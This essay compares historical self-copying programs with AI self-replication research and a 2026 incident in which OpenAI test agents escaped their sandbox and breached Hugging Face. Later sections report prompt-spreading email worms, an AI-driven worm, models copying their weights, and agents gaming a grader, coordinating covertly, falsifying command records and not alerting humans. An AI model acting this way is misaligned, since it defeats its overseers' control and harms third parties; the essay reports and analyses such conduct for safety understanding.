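Whether Morris should have foreseen the overload depends partly on what earlier self-copying programs had done. By November 1988 there were at least three precedents: a guessing game on Univac mainframes, an experiment at Xerox and a Christmas greeting on IBM's network. Welchia in 2003 and the Samy worm in 2005 also caused trouble, even though the Morris worm was already famous.

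### ANIMAL, which spread as planned

ANIMAL was a game that asked questions to guess which animal the player had in mind. John Walker wrote a version for Univac computers in 1974, and so many other sites wanted it that he grew tired of mailing them magnetic tapes. In January 1975 he wrote a routine called PERVADE to distribute the game for him, as he explains in *The Animal Episode*.

Whenever somebody played the game, PERVADE started a second process that looked through all the directories open to that player. It put a copy of the game in any directory that had none, and replaced older versions. Other people shared some of those directories, so they found the game and spread it further by playing. Once a user with system privileges played, the game entered the system library, and within days it was in every directory on the machine. PERVADE used only the player's own rights, so it exploited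 no flaw. The game reached other sites on tapes they routinely exchanged, and took about a week to get from San Francisco to a company machine near Washington.

Walker limited the game to one copy per directory and took great care not to overwrite anybody's files. Both precautions worked, but he set no limit on the number of sites. The main surprise came from an obscure Univac feature that ran the newest program in a directory when a user typed the directory's name. Because the game was now the newest program, engineers trying to run a thermal design program got the game instead, which asked them to think of an animal.

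The copying ended by luck in 1976, when Univac released an operating system that stored its file tables in a new format. PERVADE could no longer identify any directory as safe to copy into. Walker's colleagues had earlier proposed a second self-copying program to find and remove the first. Walker pointed out that the second program would have to find every copy, including those on archive tapes, since a single remaining copy could start the spread again.

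Walker wanted ANIMAL to spread, and its copies never accumulated, so it was not a case of runaway replication. But he had not asked the owners of the other machines for permission, and he says he hoped the episode would make them think about what a malicious author could have done.

### A bad night at Xerox

Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto had more than 100 computers on a local network, and many of them did nothing at night except test their own memory. In *The "Worm" Programs*, Shoch and Hupp (1982) describe how they used these idle machines. One of their programs displayed a cartoon of the day on screens around the building, and another telephoned people at times they had requested. Shoch and Hupp used "worm" for a whole group of cooperating copies, each on its own machine.

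Each copy carried a limit, the number of machines that the group should occupy, and the copies regularly sent one another status reports. If one stopped reporting, the others treated it as lost and searched for a replacement. They could load themselves only onto a machine that reported that it was idle and accepted a request to restart. To reassure users, Shoch and Hupp left out any code that could write to a local disk.

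One night Shoch and Hupp left a few copies of their worm running on a small number of machines. By morning dozens of machines had crashed, and when anyone restarted one, the worm copied itself onto it and it crashed again. Shoch and Hupp guessed that a copy had been corrupted while moving between machines and could no longer start properly. The worm therefore never reached its target number of copies, so the remaining ones kept spreading to more machines and crashing them. Nobody knew which machines still had running copies, and some of the machines were in locked rooms.

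Shoch and Hupp had prepared for this with a network message to stop every copy. It worked at once, but left about 100 dead machines around the building.

Shoch and Hupp later identified other ways for a group to outgrow its target size. For example, if somebody disconnected the middle of the network cable, a group of two would split, each copy would start a replacement for the other, and there would be four copies when the cable was reconnected. One remedy was to have a copy shut itself down if it kept failing to receive reports, on the assumption that it was the faulty one. They also wrote a separate "worm watcher" program that could shrink or stop a group that grew too large. After the initial tests their worms ran without trouble, one of them for more than a month.

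Morris's reinfection check had the same weakness as the early Xerox programs, because a copy that received no proper answer carried on. Six years before Morris released his worm, Shoch and Hupp wrote in a leading computing journal that the biggest problem in managing a worm was controlling its growth.

### The Christmas Tree

In December 1987 a student at a university in Clausthal-Zellerfeld, West Germany, wrote a program that drew a Christmas tree on the screen. According to Virus Bulletin (1990), the student claimed it was meant to send greetings to friends within the university. While it drew the tree, the program read two files listing the people the user corresponded with, sent itself to all of them, and then deleted itself. It was not a virus, because it did not insert itself into other programs, and not quite a worm, because it needed each recipient to run it.

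Nothing in CHRISTMA EXEC limited the number of recipients or kept it inside the university. It could spread only if recipients ran it, but they readily did so because it looked like a greeting from someone they knew. If each run sends out 50 copies, the program will spread as long as more than one recipient in 50 runs it. Ducklin (2022), in *The CHRISTMA EXEC network worm*, stresses that the program damaged no files and that all the harm came from the traffic.

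The university was on a European academic network with links to an American one, which in turn connected to IBM's internal network. Accounts of what happened there differ. Virus Bulletin dates the first infection to 9 December, the first inside IBM to 15 December and a standstill to 17 December. But an IBM spokeswoman quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Does Your Computer Have a Virus?* said that the program spread through IBM on 11 December and that staff trapped it the same day. Containment therefore took either two days from the first infection or more than a week. The spokeswoman spoke soon after the event, but she called it "an inconvenience, really", which is milder than what IBM's own researchers later wrote. Capek, Chess and colleagues (2003) describe clogged networks worldwide, and their co-author Steve White recalls in Time that the company's mail system crashed.

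Some people asked at once whether the internet was vulnerable too. Ross Patterson, a network user, replied on 21 December 1987, "Not to this one" (quoted in Frantz, 1999, *Melissa won't be at the Mozilla.org party*). He reasoned that the internet had few of the right IBM systems, no way to send a stranger a file ready to run, and no equally good source of addresses. This was reasonable for the Christmas Tree, but sendmail's debugging mode did let a stranger send a program and have it run. Eleven months later, the Morris worm found plenty of targets in lists of trusted hosts and other files Patterson had not mentioned.

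### Welchia, the worm that was meant to help

In August 2003 a worm called Blaster infected at least 100,000 Windows computers. A week later an unknown author released Welchia, also called Nachi, which entered through the same flaw, deleted Blaster, installed Microsoft's patch and restarted the machine. The code suggests that the author meant to clean up, because it is hard to see why anybody would add those steps otherwise.

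Welchia had an expiry date, which the Morris worm lacked. UC Davis' *Campus Identifies "Nachi" (aka "Welchia") Internet Worm* warned users that the worm would reportedly delete itself on 1 January 2004, and it largely did. Szor (2005), in *Strategies of Computer Worms*, reports that a decoy computer had logged attacks from about 30,000 systems by then, after which the attacks dropped suddenly. Szor adds that many worms have faulty stop routines and never stop, and that other people sometimes release a worm again with its stop routine removed.

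Welchia did much of its harm in the first week, which the date did nothing to prevent. It sent large numbers of test messages to find new targets. Time's *Attack Of The World Wide Worms* also blames the repair, because many computers on one company's network would download it at once and bring the network down. Air Canada passengers queued in Vancouver while staff checked them in by hand, CBS News reported. The worm infected thousands of computers on the US Navy's network, according to Weaver (2003) and Route Fifty's *Welchia worm slows Navy's net to a crawl* (2003), and Weaver cites a report that three quarters of the network was unusable. A Navy official told Route Fifty that he wished he had installed Microsoft's repair two days earlier. Weaver, a computer scientist at Berkeley, thought the episode should settle the argument against "defensive worms".

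Welchia did not get rid of Blaster either. In *The Blaster Worm*, Bailey, Cooke and colleagues (2005) found Blaster still active despite a removal tool from Microsoft and an "antiworm", presumably Welchia. A new version of Welchia appeared in February 2004 to remove a different worm, and Virus Bulletin's *More core wars* (2004) predicted that it would win the same "misplaced accolades" as the first.

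### Samy

Samy Kamkar, aged 19, wanted more friends on MySpace, then a leading social network. In October 2005 he found a way to hide a short program in his profile page so that it ran in the browser of anyone who viewed the page. The program made the viewer's account send him a friend request, then added the words "but most of all, samy is my hero" and a copy of itself to the viewer's profile, so anyone who viewed that profile would get it too.

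The program checked whether a profile already mentioned Samy and, if so, did not add another copy. This check worked, but nothing limited how many profiles the program could spread to. By Kamkar's own account, he had a little over 200 requests after about eight hours and calculated that he would get 600 a day. An hour later the number had more than doubled, and he realised that the growth was exponential. He had a million requests in less than 20 hours. That increase from 200 takes about 12 doublings, or roughly one an hour. MySpace took the whole site offline to remove the program. Kamkar later pleaded guilty to a computer crime under California law and, like Morris, received probation.

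### Comparing the cases

| Program | Purpose | Built-in limit | Why the limit failed | Time to containment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris worm, 1988 | Spread widely without notice | A check meant to remove extra copies on a host | Copies skipped or failed the check, and losers kept working | About two days at most sites |
| ANIMAL, 1975 | Distribute a game | One copy per directory | It held | About a year, with no attempt to stop it |
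| Xerox worms, about 1980 | Use idle computers | A fixed number of copies | Probably a corrupted copy | Overnight |
| Christmas Tree, 1987 | Greet friends, by the author's account | None on recipients | There was none to fail | Two days, or more than a week |
| Welchia, 2003 | Apparently to remove Blaster | An expiry date | It held, but did not restrict traffic | More than four months |
| Samy, 2005 | Gain friends on MySpace | One copy per profile | It held, but did not restrict the number of profiles | Less than a day |

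In three of the five other cases, the limit did what its author had written it to do. Welchia and Samy caused trouble because their authors had limited one quantity while another grew. Only the Xerox case resembles Morris's faulty limit. The Morris worm is also the only one of the six whose main harm came from copies piling up on the same machine. According to a 1990 Virus Bulletin report, Morris told the jury that he had designed the worm to make one copy on each host, and he called the program a "dismal failure". Samy did achieve one copy per profile, but all the profiles depended on MySpace's servers, so the site still had to shut down.

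Overload did most of the harm in the Morris, Christmas Tree and Welchia cases. The machines at Xerox crashed, probably because a copy of the program was corrupted. None of these programs needed destructive code to cause trouble, and small trials would not have revealed the problem in most of them. A test on a few machines could have shown that Welchia installed the repair correctly, but not what would happen when thousands of computers downloaded it at once.

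How quickly a program could be contained depended heavily on who controlled the network. Xerox, IBM and MySpace each ran their own systems and could block or stop a program everywhere on them. Nobody could do that for the internet in 1988 or 2003. Xerox's programmers also had their users' cooperation, so they could build in a stop message without worrying about who else might send it.

Morris was trying to keep his worm running against the wishes of the machines' owners, and an easy way to stop it would have helped them. The fear of impostors that led him to the one-in-seven rule was realistic. Virus Bulletin's 1990 article advises administrators to block a later worm by running a dummy process that the worm would mistake for a copy of itself. Unlike Shoch and Hupp, an author who hides a program from the people whose machines it uses therefore has a reason to weaken its limits.

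### A biased sample

These cases show that the Morris worm was not a freak event, but they cannot show how often self-copying programs run away, because programs that stayed within their limits usually left little record. Some failures also went unrecorded, since companies and governments generally kept quiet about outbreaks, according to the Los Angeles Times. *Trends in Viruses and Worms* (Chen, 2003) counts more than 70,000 known viruses, of which only hundreds were circulating. That suggests most such programs never spread far, although many may have failed to spread because they worked badly.

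Retelling adds to the bias because it can make a harmless program look like a runaway one. Walker found that ANIMAL had become a legend by 1985, and a book published in 1990 wrongly described it as growing until it clogged the system's disks.

Just before Christmas 1988, seven weeks after the Morris worm, somebody at a Swiss university released another worm on DECnet, a separate international network of computers made by the Digital Equipment Corporation. Green and Sisson (1989), in *The "Father Christmas Worm"*, estimate that it reached 6,000 computers, which is also the best-known estimate for the Morris worm, but it ran on only a small percentage of them. It recognised its own copies by name and made only one on each host, and it is now far less well known than the Morris worm.

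## What have experiments shown about AI systems that copy themselves?

Walker, Morris and Kamkar each wrote a fixed routine to copy their programs. Since 2024, researchers have built systems in which a language model does some of the copying or works out where the copies can go. They have described three quite different things as AI that replicates itself:

- *Spreading text* is a message that leads one AI assistant to repeat the message in its own output, where another assistant reads it and repeats it again. Neither the assistant's software nor its model moves to a new computer.
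- An *AI-driven worm* is a worm that uses a language model to work out how to break into each host.
- A *self-copying model* installs and starts its own weights on another computer, which is autonomous replication.

*Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) uses "self-replication" in another sense, taken from the study of artificial life. A model writes a program that trains its successor, and mistakes in the program become inherited mutations. Each generation needs a full training run, so this process has little in common with a worm.

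Morris intended his worm to copy itself, but it did so faster than he intended. An experiment can therefore reproduce the worm's spread without reproducing the accident. If researchers tell an AI system to copy itself and it succeeds, they have measured an ability, and nothing has gone wrong. Copying that nobody asked for would be an accident, though a different one from Morris's. The amount of help also matters, because a system given a password and a copying tool has much less to do than one given neither.

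### Text that spreads between assistants

The best-known example of spreading text is Morris II, described in *Here Comes The AI Worm* (Cohen, Bitton and Nassi, 2024). Morris II is named after the 1988 worm because students at Cornell developed both.

Morris II targeted email assistants that draft replies automatically. Before writing a reply, the assistant searches the user's stored mail for relevant messages and gives them to the language model as background. The worm was an email whose text led the model to repeat that text in its reply, along with email addresses and phone numbers from the user's other messages. The recipient's assistant then stored the reply and could pass the text on in its own replies.

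Cohen and colleagues wrote their own email program for the test, ran it on virtual machines on their laptops, and filled it with 50 real emails from one author's account. They measured how often the search picked out the infected email, and how often the model then copied the text exactly and leaked personal data. Multiplying the two gives the chance that an incoming email leads to a new infection. With Google's Gemini Pro, the results depended heavily on how many stored emails the model received as background:

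| Stored emails given to the model | Search finds the infected email | Model copies it and leaks data | Emails received per new infection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 15 | 5–10% | 100% | 10 to 20 |
| 20 to 30 | 20–60% | 40–80% | 2 to 5 |
| 35 to 50 | 65–100% | 0–30% | About 10 |

With more background, the search was more likely to retrieve the infected email, but the model was less likely to copy it. GPT-4 followed a similar pattern. These rates come from 250 separate queries, not from a complete outbreak.

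*Here Comes the AI Worm* (Cohen, 2025) reports on a later version in which each infected assistant infected 20 others within one to three days. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a review of such attacks, says that the updated study used 2,000 emails from 20 employees of the energy company Enron, and that in one set-up about one in five generated messages infected a new assistant. At that rate, an assistant would have to send about 100 messages to infect 20 others, so the worm's speed depends on how much mail each assistant answers. The review concludes that Morris II shows such a worm is feasible, but that nobody has observed one spreading through public email.

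The model in these tests copied the text on instructions from the attacker, not from the assistant's owner. Morris II fits the definition of a virus better than that of a worm, because the text does nothing until an assistant reads it. In that respect it resembles the Christmas Tree program of 1987, except that an automatic assistant reads the infected email without anyone clicking on anything.

*The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) surveys 36 attacks that work through text given to a model and classifies three of them as AI worms. One of the three, a demonstration called AgentHopper, spread among AI coding assistants through shared code repositories.

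Two studies from the second half of 2026 tested how text spreads within groups of agents and got rather different results. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) set up teams of six coding agents with a shared programming project. They instructed only one agent in each team to hold an idea and spread it by private message. They counted an agent as infected only if the notes it kept for itself clearly promoted the idea.

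A love of whales spread well among the agents, and in one run a team of Claude Haiku 4.5 agents started a project to preserve whale sounds. Harmful ideas generally spread less well. The belief that AI should dominate humans spread among agents running DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Claude Haiku 4.5. When the first agent could message only one other agent, the idea usually didn't spread beyond that second agent. A short warning in the agents' instructions protected them almost completely. Papadopoulos and colleagues call the risk "real but currently limited".

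*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) reports much wider spread, even though the assistants in its simulations could not contact one another. Each belonged to a different user and had a private memory, and the text could travel only in files that the users exchanged. In the larger simulations, the text reached 60 to 80 per cent of assistants running GPT-5.6 Luna, through chains of up to eight assistants.

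The attackers in that study had several advantages. The researchers tuned the text separately for each model, and in the main experiments a server under the attacker's control put a fresh copy of the text into each new file. Without that server, assistants tended to shorten or paraphrase the text, so it decayed as it passed from one to the next. The Morris worm did not decay this way because it sent exact copies of its files. A company could block the stronger version of the attack by stopping its assistants from contacting unknown servers. The high figure therefore shows what a well-prepared attacker might achieve, while the results of Papadopoulos and colleagues are a better guide to whether ideas would spread by persuasion alone.

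### A worm that works out its own attacks

In June 2026, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, a group based mainly at the University of Toronto, described the AI-driven worm that an expert in Fortune compared with Morris's. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, they investigated whether a language model could replace the fixed list of attacks that earlier worms carried. Administrators could keep out the Morris worm by closing the three routes it used, but they can't block a worm this way if it works out an attack for each machine.

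Guan and colleagues released their worm from one machine into an isolated network of 33 virtual computers running many versions of Linux and Windows. They did this 15 times, for seven days each, without human involvement. On average, the worm gained full control of 23.1 computers (70 per cent) and copied itself to 20.4 (62 per cent). The paper gives the first share as 73.8 per cent of the network, but that figure matches 23.1 divided by 31.3, the average number of vulnerabilities the worm correctly identified, rather than by 33. The longest line of descent was seven generations.

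Only 44 per cent of individual attacks gave the worm full control. The others usually failed because the model had chosen a sensible attack but written faulty code for it. Repeated attempts compensated for these failures, as other copies kept returning to a difficult host and trying something different.

The worm needed little hardware by AI standards. Guan and colleagues used an unmodified open-weight model from 2025, whose weights anyone could download. It ran on a single GPU, the type of processor used for AI, with 80 gigabytes of memory. Only five of the 33 hosts counted as having a suitable GPU, and copies on the other hosts sent their prompts to a model running elsewhere.

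In the main runs, that model ran on GPUs that the researchers provided, so the 62 per cent refers to copies of the worm's software without the model. In a separate test on machines with their own GPUs, the worm also installed and started the model in 22 of 32 attempts (69 per cent).

Guan and colleagues deliberately built the program to spread and gave it ready-made tools for packing up its code, installing the other software it needed and launching the copy. It used these tools to copy itself to 88 per cent of the hosts it had taken over. The model kept making errors when it tried to copy itself without them.

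On several occasions, the worm rewrote its own code after an attack or a copying attempt had failed, sometimes to get around security controls on the machine. Guan and colleagues had not instructed it to do this, and as a result they could not trust the worm's own records of where it had spread. They checked the hosts independently and kept all safety barriers outside the virtual machines, where the worm could not alter them.

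The experiment did not recreate the Morris worm's best-known failure, in which copies repeatedly infected the same machines. Before attacking a host, a copy reserved it through a shared service so that no other copy would attack it at the same time, and copies skipped hosts that already had the worm. Morris's copies shared no records and looked for one another only after reaching a host. The number of infected hosts in the Toronto test also grew at a roughly steady rate at first and then slowed, whereas the Morris worm's growth sped up. A network of 33 machines may be too small to show exponential growth, so the test gives little idea of how such a worm would multiply on the internet.

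It also gives no estimate of how many real computers the worm could enter. The researchers planted at least one weakness in every host, and no host had software to detect or block an intruder. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that a real network would mix vulnerable machines with well-protected ones. They also left out features that would have helped the worm hide.

Guan and colleagues also ran a smaller test that is harder to discount, using three more hosts with flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training had ended. The worm could look up published information about the flaws, and it gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts. The Morris worm could not gain new attacks after its release, but a worm that can look up a new flaw might exploit it before administrators install the fix.

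### Models that set up copies of themselves

The first widely discussed claim that a model could copy itself came from Fudan University in Shanghai. In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) reported that two systems had done so, one based on Meta's Llama 3.1 and the other on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Both models were open-weight and weaker than the best models of the time. The "red line" in the title refers to statements by AI researchers that no system should be able to copy itself without human approval.

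In March 2025, Pan, Dai and colleagues published a larger study, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, which tested 32 models ten times each. A trial succeeded if the system started a separate copy of itself, with the same model and software, and the copy answered a tester's greeting. Eleven models succeeded at least once, and the best succeeded in seven of its ten trials. A model with 14 billion parameters, small enough to run on a personal computer, succeeded in three.

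"No human intervention" in the title means that nobody helped once a trial had begun. The researchers told each system to replicate itself and gave it a valid login for the copy's destination. This was a container, a closed-off part of the same physical server, with access to a suitable GPU. The system still had to work out which files to move, install some missing software and start everything in the right order.

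OpenAI and Google DeepMind had tested their own models on related tasks, and the models could do only a few of them. Pan and colleagues argue that those tests failed to bring out the models' full abilities, partly because of the software around the model. That may be right, but giving a model a valid login and a machine to use also removes the need to get hold of a computer, which could be the hardest part of copying in the real world.

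In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published RepliBench, a set of tests that splits self-copying into four areas: obtaining money and computing power, obtaining the model's weights, installing them on a new machine, and keeping them running there. According to the summary in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50 per cent on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks.

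That score is generous because it counts a task as passed if the model succeeds at least once in ten tries. If the tries are independent, a model that succeeds 7 per cent of the time has a 52 per cent chance of passing. RepliBench also scored each skill separately and did not test the whole sequence. If copying took four steps and each worked half the time, the whole sequence would succeed about one time in 16.

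In a test by Air and colleagues at the AI safety group Palisade Research, an AI agent had to find a flaw in a website, use it to get a login for the server, move a model's weights there and start the model. The researchers told the agent to do all this and named the target. A run counted as a success if the new copy answered questions.

| Model running the agent | Weights it copied | Working copies / all runs | Refusals | Success rate without refusals |
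|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 2 / 36 | 0 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen3.5-122B | 6 / 43 | 6 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B | 29 / 40 | 4 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 / 50 | 3 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 / 127 | 42 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 12 / 82 | 46 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Its own | 9 / 124 | 77 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 16 / 59 | 11 | 33% |

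The highest rates in the table are for agents that installed a different model rather than copying themselves. Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their models on their own servers, so the Claude and GPT agents had no access to them and installed a Qwen model instead. Only the Qwen agents copied themselves. Leaving out refusals also raises the rates of some models considerably. GPT-5.4 succeeded in 33 per cent of the runs in which it cooperated, which is the better measure of its ability, but in only 15 per cent of all runs, which better reflects what happened when it was simply asked.

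The Claude models had less trouble breaking into the server than producing a working copy. Claude Opus 4 took full control of the server in all 36 runs but produced only two working copies, while Opus 4.6, released nine months later, produced 29. Most of the improvement was in moving and starting the weights, which is ordinary technical work that developers want their models to do well. The newest Claude and GPT models in the test date from February and March 2026, so later ones may well do better.

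The researchers also tested whether a copy could make another copy. In one run, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours 41 minutes, using a different flaw each time. Nobody intervened after the first instruction, and each copy passed that instruction on to the next. A single run shows that such a chain is possible, but not how often it would work. For the larger Qwen3.5-122B, the success rates at the three steps were 19, 9 and 6 per cent. With one try at each step, the whole chain would work about one time in a thousand.

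A population of copies grows only if each copy makes more than one new copy on average. If a model succeeds one time in three, each copy would therefore need to find more than three suitable targets on average. Air and colleagues supplied the targets, and they think finding vulnerable servers with the right hardware would be the main obstacle outside the laboratory.

Critics focused on how easy those targets were. Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* cites a Guardian quote from Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive security specialist, who compared the test environments to "soft jelly" and expected much less alarming results in a company with even moderate monitoring. Air and colleagues concede much of this. Each website had one simple flaw and no defences, and each stored a login for the server, which real websites rarely do.

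Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's director, who co-wrote the paper, told The Guardian that the world was quickly approaching a point where nobody could shut down an AI that had copied itself to thousands of computers. The experiment supports the claim that models are improving fast at each step, but it did not test copying on anything like that scale. Experts who spoke to Live Science were more worried about criminals using AI agents to automate familiar attacks, a danger that exists even if models only follow their users' instructions and never copy themselves unprompted.

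### Do models copy themselves unprompted?

A few studies have tested whether AI systems copy themselves without being asked. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) distinguishes the ability to copy from what triggers it, and describes a test in which the agent's task does not mention copying. The agent manages a service on a Kubernetes cluster, a group of computers with software that starts and stops programs across them. The researchers put the service under pressure, for example with heavy traffic, and watch whether the agent copies itself.

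*Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) tested more than 20 agents on realistic tasks of this sort and found significant risks of self-copying. Air and colleagues report that over half of the models tried to copy themselves. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to an accident, but the result is less surprising because starting another copy of an overloaded program is routine on such a cluster, and the agents already had the tools and permission to do it. An agent that starts too many copies there could waste a lot of computing power, much as the Morris worm did, without escaping from anywhere.

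Pan and colleagues also describe a case of copying "without explicit instructions". They gave a system a file announcing that an upgrade would permanently shut it down, and told it to keep itself running and protect its current work during the upgrade. It copied itself to another machine. The instruction did not include the word "copy", but there were few other ways to carry it out, and the file gave the risk of self-replication as the reason for the upgrade. The example shows that a model can choose to copy itself to achieve a goal it has been given. It is weak evidence that a model would do so without such a goal, especially as Pan and colleagues describe only one successful trial.

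A 2024 experiment by Greenblatt and colleagues, summarised by Air and colleagues, produced stronger results. After training on documents about a plan to make it comply with harmful requests, Claude 3 Opus copied its own weights out in 35 to 80 per cent of trials, compared with 0.5 per cent in a control group. The researchers had not told it to do this, but they had constructed the situation to find out whether it would. Moving the weights is only one step towards a working copy, which also needs a machine to run on.

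The evidence so far suggests that models do not try to copy themselves outside such constructed situations. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, includes a set of simplified self-replication tasks. Air and colleagues cite AISI's findings that the success rate on these tasks rose from 5 per cent in 2023 to 60 per cent in 2025, and that no model spontaneously tried to copy itself during AISI's evaluations.

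## Was the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents a comparable accident?

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke out of their sandbox during a test of hacking ability and got into Hugging Face's systems. The attack was an accident in the sense that nobody at OpenAI had chosen that target. But by every published account, OpenAI had started the agents itself, so the accident did not involve runaway copying.

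### A test with impossible tasks

The test was ExploitGym, a public set of 898 hacking tasks. In each task, an agent has to use one specified software flaw to retrieve a "flag", data that proves the break-in worked. OpenAI wanted to know the most its models could do, so it made them less likely to refuse and left off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking, as it explained in its first statement (OpenAI, 2026). The agents had no direct access to the internet and could install software only through Artifactory, a package store on OpenAI's own network that fetched programs from outside.

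Some of the tasks could not be done. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents later discussed with one another. OpenAI had trained the main model, a research prototype it never meant to release, to be unusually persistent. The other model was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public.

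The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by three researchers at METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, who spent six days at OpenAI. It describes how agents that were supposed to work alone began to leave one another messages in the names of folders in the package store. On 8 July an agent with an impossible task posted a request for help. Three hours later 53 agents had posted on this message board, and by 13 July about 1,200 had used it to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files.

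Within hours the agents had worked out how ExploitGym generated its flags, which gave them the right answer to every task. They didn't submit these answers because they had concluded from a paper about the test that a grader would read the record of their work and fail any agent that had not used the specified flaw. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking Hugging Face.

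Hugging Face and OpenAI both said at first that the agents had broken in to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues think that most of the agents were more interested in how the grader worked. They looked at 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour and found that 97 showed an interest in the grader and 89 in solutions or in records of other agents' attempts. An AI model classified the agents, and the investigators had no time to check its work in detail. But the agents' belief about the grader explains why they kept going once they had the answers.

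### From the sandbox to Hugging Face

The agents reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in the package store. On 9 July they took over a test environment that another organisation had left open on Modal, a cloud computing service, and used it as a base. The next day one of them found the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users publicly visible online and posted them on the board.

The break-in began on 11 July, when an agent uploaded a dataset that made Hugging Face's servers reveal some of their files, including passwords. That afternoon another agent ran commands on a server. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents went from running code on one server to controlling several clusters of machines in under 13 hours. They ran code on 41 servers in all and downloaded four private code repositories.

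About 700 agents took part. Many wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and a few refused to join. One that carried on wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Wijk and colleagues found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that actually alerted one.

Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions from 9 to 13 July, or roughly 160 an hour and 25 per participating agent. The true total was probably higher, because Hugging Face rebuilt the list largely from logs on the Modal base, and not every agent's work went through it. The only customer content the agents read was five datasets that seemed connected to the test. They also took internal credentials and code, but Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered any public model or dataset.

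### Who noticed, and when

The attack was already fading when Hugging Face stopped it. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the message board, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process killed them but could not identify it. Hugging Face's monitoring system, which uses a language model to sort security alerts, flagged the intrusion, and on 13 July the company locked out the remaining agents. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced the break-in three days later. The company had told law enforcement but did not know whose AI was responsible.

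OpenAI also did not know at first that its agents were responsible. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had touched OpenAI's data. Two days later, an alert about activity on its own network led it to the test. OpenAI then asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials that its investigators had found. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI learned that it was the attacker when it found out that Hugging Face had already cancelled them because of the attack.

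There had been signs of trouble for two months, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or did not act on several of them. The dates below come from OpenAI's own accounts.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note for other agents in the package store |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the store, and an OpenAI team sees some of this activity at about the same time |
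| 26 June | During an ExploitGym run, agents gain administrator control of the store |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the run, but they decide that it can continue |
| 4 July | The agents' traffic crashes the store |
| 5–6 July | OpenAI closes the known holes and rebuilds the store, which erases the first message board |
| 7 July | OpenAI restarts its hacking tests |
| 8 July | Agents build a new message board and reach the internet again |
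| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 19 July | Agents gain administrator control of a research cluster at OpenAI, and an alert starts the investigation |

Overload exposed the agents on 4 July, as it had exposed the worm in 1988. The engineers who responded found an intruder's account and fixed the flaw that had allowed it, but OpenAI says the leaders of the response did not understand the significance of the message board.

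OpenAI had software that scanned its models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but was not using it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI had improved its monitoring using the behaviour seen in this incident.

### Did any agent copy itself?

No published account suggests that an agent installed its model on another machine. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents for the test, and Wijk and colleagues trace the later surges in activity to further batches OpenAI launched on 10 and 11 July. The models ran on OpenAI's hardware throughout. The agents later took control of part of OpenAI's network and obtained credentials and cloud accounts, but OpenAI does not list model weights among the things they reached.

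The number of agents on the message board grew from one to 53 in three hours, as agents that were already running came across the board while looking for ways to cheat. This growth resembled a worm's, but the group could never become larger than the number of agents OpenAI had launched, and it shrank as soon as many of them stopped.

Several events could be mistaken for copying. About ten hours after the board appeared, its founder met an agent that introduced itself as an "exact duplicate" with the same task and far more of its computing budget left. The founder sent it a file of notes, and it went on to direct hundreds of other agents. OpenAI had started both agents, so the second was not a copy made by the first.

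On many of Hugging Face's servers, the agents also installed a small program that fetched their commands and sent back the results. This is closer to the Morris worm, which also put a small program on a captured machine, in its case to fetch the main worm. But the agents' program contained no AI model, and OpenAI says the agents installed it on each server themselves.

The agents did pass techniques to one another. One method let an agent falsify the record of its own commands, and about 7 per cent of the agents whose records the investigators examined used it. Papadopoulos and colleagues tested this kind of spreading text, though in this attack the text was useful to the agents that adopted it.

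On 19 July, after the original agents had been stopped, agents running a different OpenAI model found keys and code that the earlier ones had stored in the package store, and used them to regain administrator control. The use of the store as a message board may also have persisted through training. OpenAI had trained the main model during the weeks when the first board existed, and found that unauthorised communication became more common over one training run. Two days after OpenAI erased the first board, agents running the main model built another.

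OpenAI chose how many agents to run, so the incident was neither autonomous nor runaway replication. The agents acted where OpenAI had not meant them to, whereas Morris misjudged how many copies of his worm there would be.

### How consequential was it?

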